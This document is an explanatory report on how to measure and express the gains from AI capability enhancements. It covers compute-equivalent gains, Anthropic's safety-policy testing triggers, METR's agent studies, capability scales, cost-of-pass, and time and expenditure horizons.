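Some forecasters still find a single scale useful. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers how fast AI would improve after AI systems fully automated research at an AI company. Estimates of this usually start from how much faster algorithmic research would go, so they are expressed in effective compute. The post's median forecast is an increase of about 6 orders of magnitude in the first year. It then discusses what such an increase would mean in practice, since a multiple of compute doesn't by itself describe what a model can do.

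Aschenbrenner (2024) keeps enhancements separate from effective compute in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay on the future of AI. He projects that effective compute will grow by about half an order of magnitude a year from physical compute and another half from better algorithms. He counts the change from chatbot to agent as "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. His chart of effective compute covers only base models and excludes unhobbling.

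Readers have sometimes counted unhobbling as a separate gain of half an order of magnitude a year. Over four years, this would raise the projected growth in effective compute from 10,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold.

It seems better to keep enhancement gains separate from effective compute for the change Aschenbrenner has in mind, which is turning a bare model into an agent. That change often has no finite gain, as explained earlier, so there is no number to add. The drawback is that an important part of the forecast then has no number. A combined scale is easier to defend for a short period and a fixed set of tests, where the forecaster can measure the enhancements together on current models.

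### The triggers in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic faced this problem when deciding how often to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. This definition covered some enhancements, but the policy gave loss on a test set as an example of how to track effective compute. That loss doesn't reflect the benefit of a better prompt or tool, so the three-month tests were needed to cover those improvements.

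The policy also set a target of a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, which left a factor of 1.5 for enhancements discovered in the meantime, assuming that the gains multiply. At Anthropic's later estimate of 3-fold a year, three months of enhancements would multiply effective compute by about 1.3, which is within the 1.5. At Lifland and colleagues' central estimate of 10-fold a year, they would multiply it by about 1.8, and the buffer would be too small.

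Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. According to the changelog, the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques such as best-of-n and chain-of-thought prompting, and that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It said its methods could not yet predict a buffer with confidence. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post, objected that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, instead of committing to one at least every six months.

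Version 2.2, from May 2025, required a full assessment if either of two conditions was met:

- the model's results on automated tests in risky domains had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them
- six months of progress in fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolds and similar methods had accumulated

Anthropic measured progress in post-training enhancements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. It described combining them with effective compute in one measure as ongoing research.

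Yet the 35-fold estimate, which combines them, appears in the same document. Anthropic used it to define one of its most serious thresholds, the point at which AI speeds up AI development so much that two years of average progress happen in one. Two years at 35-fold a year is a factor of 35², which the policy rounds to 1,000. Without the factor of 3 for enhancements, the threshold would be about 140. With Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 10-fold a year in place of the 3, it would be about 14,000. An informal estimate may be good enough to illustrate a threshold about the pace of progress, but 1,000 is too uncertain to serve as a precise test.

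Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around published safety goals and regular Risk Reports, and omits the chapter on capability assessment that had contained both triggers. According to an unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the company must also publish a discussion of the risks when a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. Version 3.0 kept the threshold of two years' progress in one. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that this threshold refers to a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet it.

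## Other ways to report what an enhancement adds

Calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires a baseline curve, which is often missing, flat or too short. Researchers can instead report what an enhancement adds in benchmark points, model generations, money or human working time, or on a shared capability scale.

### Scores at several model sizes

The simplest report gives the scores with and without the enhancement for several sizes of one model family. For a model trained with compute C, the improvement is

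Δ(C) = p*(C) − p(C)

On the curves fitted to Ruan and colleagues' data, chain-of-thought prompting raises GSM8K scores by about 10 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, 17 for the 13-billion model and 44 for the 70-billion model. Anyone can check the 44-point gain by testing the existing model with and without chain-of-thought prompting, but that model's compute-equivalent gain of 71 depends on a comparison with an unenhanced model that nobody has trained.

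Researchers should test the model on the same tasks with and without the enhancement, so that they can compare the results task by task. Suppose a model solves 60 of 200 tasks, and an enhancement lets it solve 20 of the tasks it had failed but makes it fail 4 that it had solved. Its score rises by 8 percentage points, and the task-by-task comparison gives a standard error of about 2.4 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a standard error of 4.7 points, and a researcher might then dismiss the improvement as chance.

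As earlier sections explained, points near the top of a test are worth more than points in the middle. *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a July 2026 note by Tom Cunningham of METR, describes a scale that allows for this, the "number of nines":

nines = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Raising a score from 90 to 99 per cent adds one nine, as does raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Raising it from 40 to 45 per cent adds only 0.04 of a nine. Counting nines suits uses where reliability matters most, but a perfect score counts as infinite.

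### The gap between model generations

Many people have used successive versions of GPT and have some sense of how much better each one was. An enhancement's effect can therefore be expressed as a share of that step:

G = (p* − p) / (p_new − p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the scores of two successive models in the same set-up.

METR (2024) used this comparison to help evaluators decide how wide a safety margin to leave. It built agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of GPT-4, including the raw pretrained model. It tested them on 195 tasks from 12 families, such as repairing faulty servers, building simple web services and answering science questions with a browser. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

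With a basic scaffold, the raw GPT-4 solved 5 per cent of the tasks and the June 2023 release solved 30 per cent. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38 per cent.

METR estimates that OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, about the same as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and so equivalent to roughly one model generation. METR's own enhancements added 8 points, or about 0.3 generations, but this gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concludes that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. However, METR tried only some of the obvious techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service.

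Some likely errors make the figures too high. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and it kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had some success on them. Another error would make the unit, the gap between generations, too large. METR developed its scaffold mainly for GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may have scored lower than it could have. If equal effort had added 5 points to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, the gap would have been about 21 points, and OpenAI's post-training would have been worth 1.2 generations.

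A generation also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of compute. Outside estimates suggest GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, but the two models may also have differed in data and training methods, so an enhancement worth one generation does not necessarily have a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Lifland and colleagues still suggest that comparing enhancements with actual progress may give readers a better sense of their size than comparing them with extra compute alone.

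The improvement from one model generation to the next also varies. Epoch AI reports that, measured by how long tasks take people, GPT-4 could complete tasks 36 times as long as GPT-3 could, and GPT-5 could complete tasks 25 times as long as GPT-4 could.

### A shared capability scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that they can compare models that took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to regularly updated data and uses different units. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

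score = σ(α × (A − D))

Here σ is the logistic function from earlier sections, A is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When A equals D, the predicted score is 50 per cent. The slope α depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, α is large and scores rise steeply once models reach that level.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The data determine only relative positions, so the researchers set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 (high) 2.28 and GPT-5 (high) 2.65.

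The fit does not use training compute, which enters only in a second step. For models trained in the same way, Ho and colleagues assume a straight line:

A = k × ln C + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and the intercept b reflects the quality of the training methods. The slopes for three families of Llama models were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. At that average, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units.

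If an enhancement raises a model's capability from A to A*, this line converts the rise into a compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = e^((A* − A) / k)

For example, o1 is 0.51 units above GPT-4o, which gives a gain of about 21. The lowest and highest of the three slopes give gains of 70 and 13. Epoch AI's earlier study put o1's gain at about 9 on GPQA Diamond. The capability scale covers many more tests, but this calculation uses a slope from Meta's models and attributes every difference between o1 and GPT-4o to reasoning training.

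It also assumes that the enhancement changes only the intercept. If b rises to b* and k stays the same, capability rises by the same amount at every model size and the gain is constant. If the slope also changes, to k*, then

ln CEG = [(b* − b) + (k* − k) × ln C] / k

If the slope is 10 per cent steeper, the gain is multiplied by 1.26 for every tenfold increase in training compute, or by 2.5 between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. The rise in capability measured on a small model would then understate the rise on a large one. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether algorithmic progress changes the slope, and assumed that it does not.

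The fit excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so an enhanced system would need scores on at least four, and its base model should be tested on the same ones. The fitted formula's predictions are typically off by about 10 points, which is more than many enhancements add, but much of that error should cancel when the two versions are compared on the same benchmarks.

A published capability score does not always measure a model without enhancements. When a model had several results on one benchmark from different methods, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which may already reflect a good prompt. They left out the many scaffolds built for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, partly because these systems are rarely tested on several benchmarks and partly because a system tuned for one benchmark would get an unrepresentative score.

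The choice of tests matters even when there are four or more. A programming scaffold would look very valuable on four programming tests and much less valuable on a mix of tests. The single number also doesn't show how models differ in which tests they do well on. Claude models, for example, tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

Ho and colleagues put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units on the scale and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1, but in the time-horizon figures the earlier step is slightly larger. The estimate for GPT-3 rests on sparse data, but the difference is another reason not to treat a generation as a standard unit.

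### Spending curves and cost-of-pass

Someone choosing whether to use an enhancement may care more about the bill than about training compute. *Metrics of Agent Ability* starts from a curve s(x), the score an agent reaches after spending x, which can be measured in dollars, tokens or time. A report can fix the spending and compare scores, or fix the score and compare the spending needed to reach it:

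improvement at spending x₀ = s*(x₀) − s(x₀)

saving at score s₀ = s⁻¹(s₀) / s*⁻¹(s₀)

Suppose a base agent scores 50 per cent for $100 and 60 per cent for $1,000, and never scores higher. With an enhancement, it scores 45 per cent for $100 and gains 25 points with every tenfold increase in spending. The enhancement lowers the score by 5 points at $100 but raises it by 10 at $1,000. It cuts the cost of scoring 60 per cent from $1,000 to about $400. The saving can't be calculated for a target of 70 per cent, because the base agent never reaches that score.

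Comparing scores at a fixed budget works well when scores have levelled off, as they had in METR's 2024 experiment. For agents that keep improving, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of score against budget. The low end indicates what people with few resources could do, and the high end what well-funded people could do. McFadyen and colleagues also found that progress between model generations came mainly from solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens, so comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score can miss much of that progress.

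The curve also depends on how researchers measure it. An agent told it has a week may plan differently from one told it has a day, so its score after the first day may differ from the final score of a one-day run. Researchers should count everything the agent uses as spending, such as the computing time for its experiments.

When an answer is simply right or wrong, the cost of an attempt and its chance of success can be combined in one figure. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this as the expected cost of getting one correct answer to a problem:

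cost-of-pass = (cost per attempt) / (probability of success)

To estimate a model's cost-of-pass on a problem, researchers run the model several times, multiply the average number of tokens by their price to get the cost of an attempt, and divide that by the success rate. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time at $0.10 an attempt has a cost-of-pass of $0.40. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite. The calculation has to be done separately for each problem, because a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 50 per cent, but running it again won't solve the rest.

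Erol and colleagues avoid infinite average costs by letting a human expert take over whenever that is cheaper. The table gives their estimates of the average cost per problem when the user can choose between one model and an expert.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $0.17 | $0.22 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | $14.07 | $8.07 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | $14.01 | $2.85 |

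If o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training, the training cut the cost of solving competition problems almost fivefold but raised the cost of solving problems that GPT-4o could already solve cheaply. Such figures become outdated quickly, since Erol and colleagues found that the lowest available cost for complex mathematics roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

They also tested techniques that need no training, and found that majority voting and having a model refine its own answers rarely justified their cost. For voting, this follows largely from the definition. Five attempts are at most five times as likely as one to include a correct answer, so even perfect selection cannot raise the success rate more than fivefold. The cost also rises about fivefold, unless the attempts share the cost of reading the question. TALE-EP, which takes the token budget into account,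 did somewhat better.

Cost-of-pass assumes that a user can recognise a correct answer for free and try again after a wrong one. If checking an answer costs h, a better measure is

(cost per attempt + h) / (probability of success)

Suppose one attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, while a vote among five attempts costs $0.50 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If checking answers is free, voting raises the average cost of a correct answer from $0.25 to $0.83. If checking each answer takes $5 of an engineer's time, voting lowers the average cost from $12.75 to $9.17.

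### How long a task takes a person

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it typically takes people, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time people on tasks of many lengths, test the model on the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve to its successes:

P(success) = σ(β × ln(h / t))

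Here t is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon. The natural measure of an enhancement is h*/h, the ratio of the horizon with it to the horizon without it.

Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts its time horizon fairly well, with each extra unit multiplying the horizon by about 40. The 0.51-unit gap between GPT-4o and o1 would therefore correspond to a horizon about 6.6 times as long. This relation comes from comparing different models, so it might not hold for an enhancement that helps only with short questions.

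The measure requires human completion times for many tasks, including some that are too long for the model to complete. Such tasks are running out, and METR (2026) notes that even its updated set, Time Horizon 1.1, has relatively few that the newest models can't do. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It would therefore be hard to tell whether an enhancement had lengthened a leading model's horizon from 16 hours to 25 or to 40.

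The data can be sparse even below the ceiling. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, notes that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. An enhancement that solved two more of these tasks would raise the success rate in that range by 14 points. The task topics were public, so a developer could also improve its result by training on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally.

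Token limits also affect the result. *Metrics of Agent Ability* cites an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute that capped agents at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap they succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. Such a cap would hide much of the benefit of an enhancement that works by using more tokens.

### How much money a person would need

Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon for tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster. It is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. With s_A for the agent's score and s_H for the person's,

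expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

They tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight high-end chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

The estimate of what human progress costs draws on interviews with two prolific contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six improvements worth 9.8 per cent in total. It also uses a language model's estimates of the effort behind each contribution, corrected because they ran low. The result is about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

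Six models then worked on the March 2026 version of the program for up to five days, each spending up to $10,000 on model use and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0, because their apparent improvements disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. The other four had horizons ranging from $600 to $3,300 (Opus 4.8), with GPT-5.5 at $2,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only some of the changes, which accounted for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected some of the others as brittle.

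The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lowest cost. The $14,400 figure is more than METR planned to spend on any run, so it presumably rests on the assumption that the agent would have made no further progress.

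METR compared models, but the same design would work for an enhancement. One model would start from the same program with and without a new scaffold, and the report would give both horizons. A scaffold that spends less on experiments is an obvious candidate, since experiments took about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. But METR expects that cheaper experiments would hardly change the horizon, because the agents had stopped improving much by the time the human line reached theirs.

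The starting point has to be recent. METR set aside runs that began from a 2024 version of the program because some models already had information about later improvements. But if agents have already worked on the program, the easiest gains may be gone. The horizon also has no finite value once an agent beats people at every budget, and it doesn't cover a person and an agent working together.

The horizon is larger than the money saved. If an agent achieves a 1 per cent improvement for $500 and then stops improving, its horizon is $2,500 at METR's estimate of human cost, but it saves only $2,000. A company should also switch to people before the horizon, as soon as the next dollar would buy more improvement from a person than from the agent.

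### One enhancement reported in six ways

Suppose a new scaffold makes a model check and revise its work before submitting it. The scaffold's developer tests it on three models, trained with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Their scores on a set of programming tasks rise from 20 to 24 per cent, from 35 to 45 per cent and from 50 to 66 per cent, respectively. The largest model's predecessor scored 30 per cent without the scaffold. The table shows six ways to report the scaffold's effect. All but the first are for the largest model.

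| Report | Result | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at three sizes | 4, 10 and 16 points higher | Comparing methods |
| Generation gap | 0.8 of a generation | Safety margins |
| Capability scale, from five varied benchmarks | 2.00 to 2.15 | Forecasting |
| Cost-of-pass on a typical task | $1.00 to $3.03 | Purchasing |
| Time horizon | 2 hours to 3.5 hours | Safety margins and forecasting |
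| Expenditure horizon | $1,000 to $1,800 | Purchasing, when the alternative is human labour |

A researcher with a rival scaffold can run it on the same three models at the same token budget and compare the scores directly. The scores also show that the original scaffold helps larger models more, which a single figure would not show.

A safety evaluator may have judged the current model safe but expect the next generation to be dangerous. If the next generation improves as much as the last one did, adding the scaffold to the current model provides most of that improvement on these tasks, so the safety margin should be wider than 0.8 of a generation. The time horizon helps if the evaluator knows roughly how long a dangerous project would take a skilled person.

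The gain of 0.8 of a generation is probably too large for a forecaster to add to a general trend, because it was measured only on programming tasks. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, so the gain of 0.15 units measured across five varied benchmarks equals about three months of progress.

The scaffold raises the cost of an attempt from $0.50 to $2.00. On a task the model already solves half the time, it can't lower the cost of a correct answer if checking is free, because the success rate can at most double while the cost of an attempt quadruples. If checking each answer costs $10 and the scaffold raises the success rate from 50% to 66%, the cost of a correct answer falls from $21.00 to $18.18.
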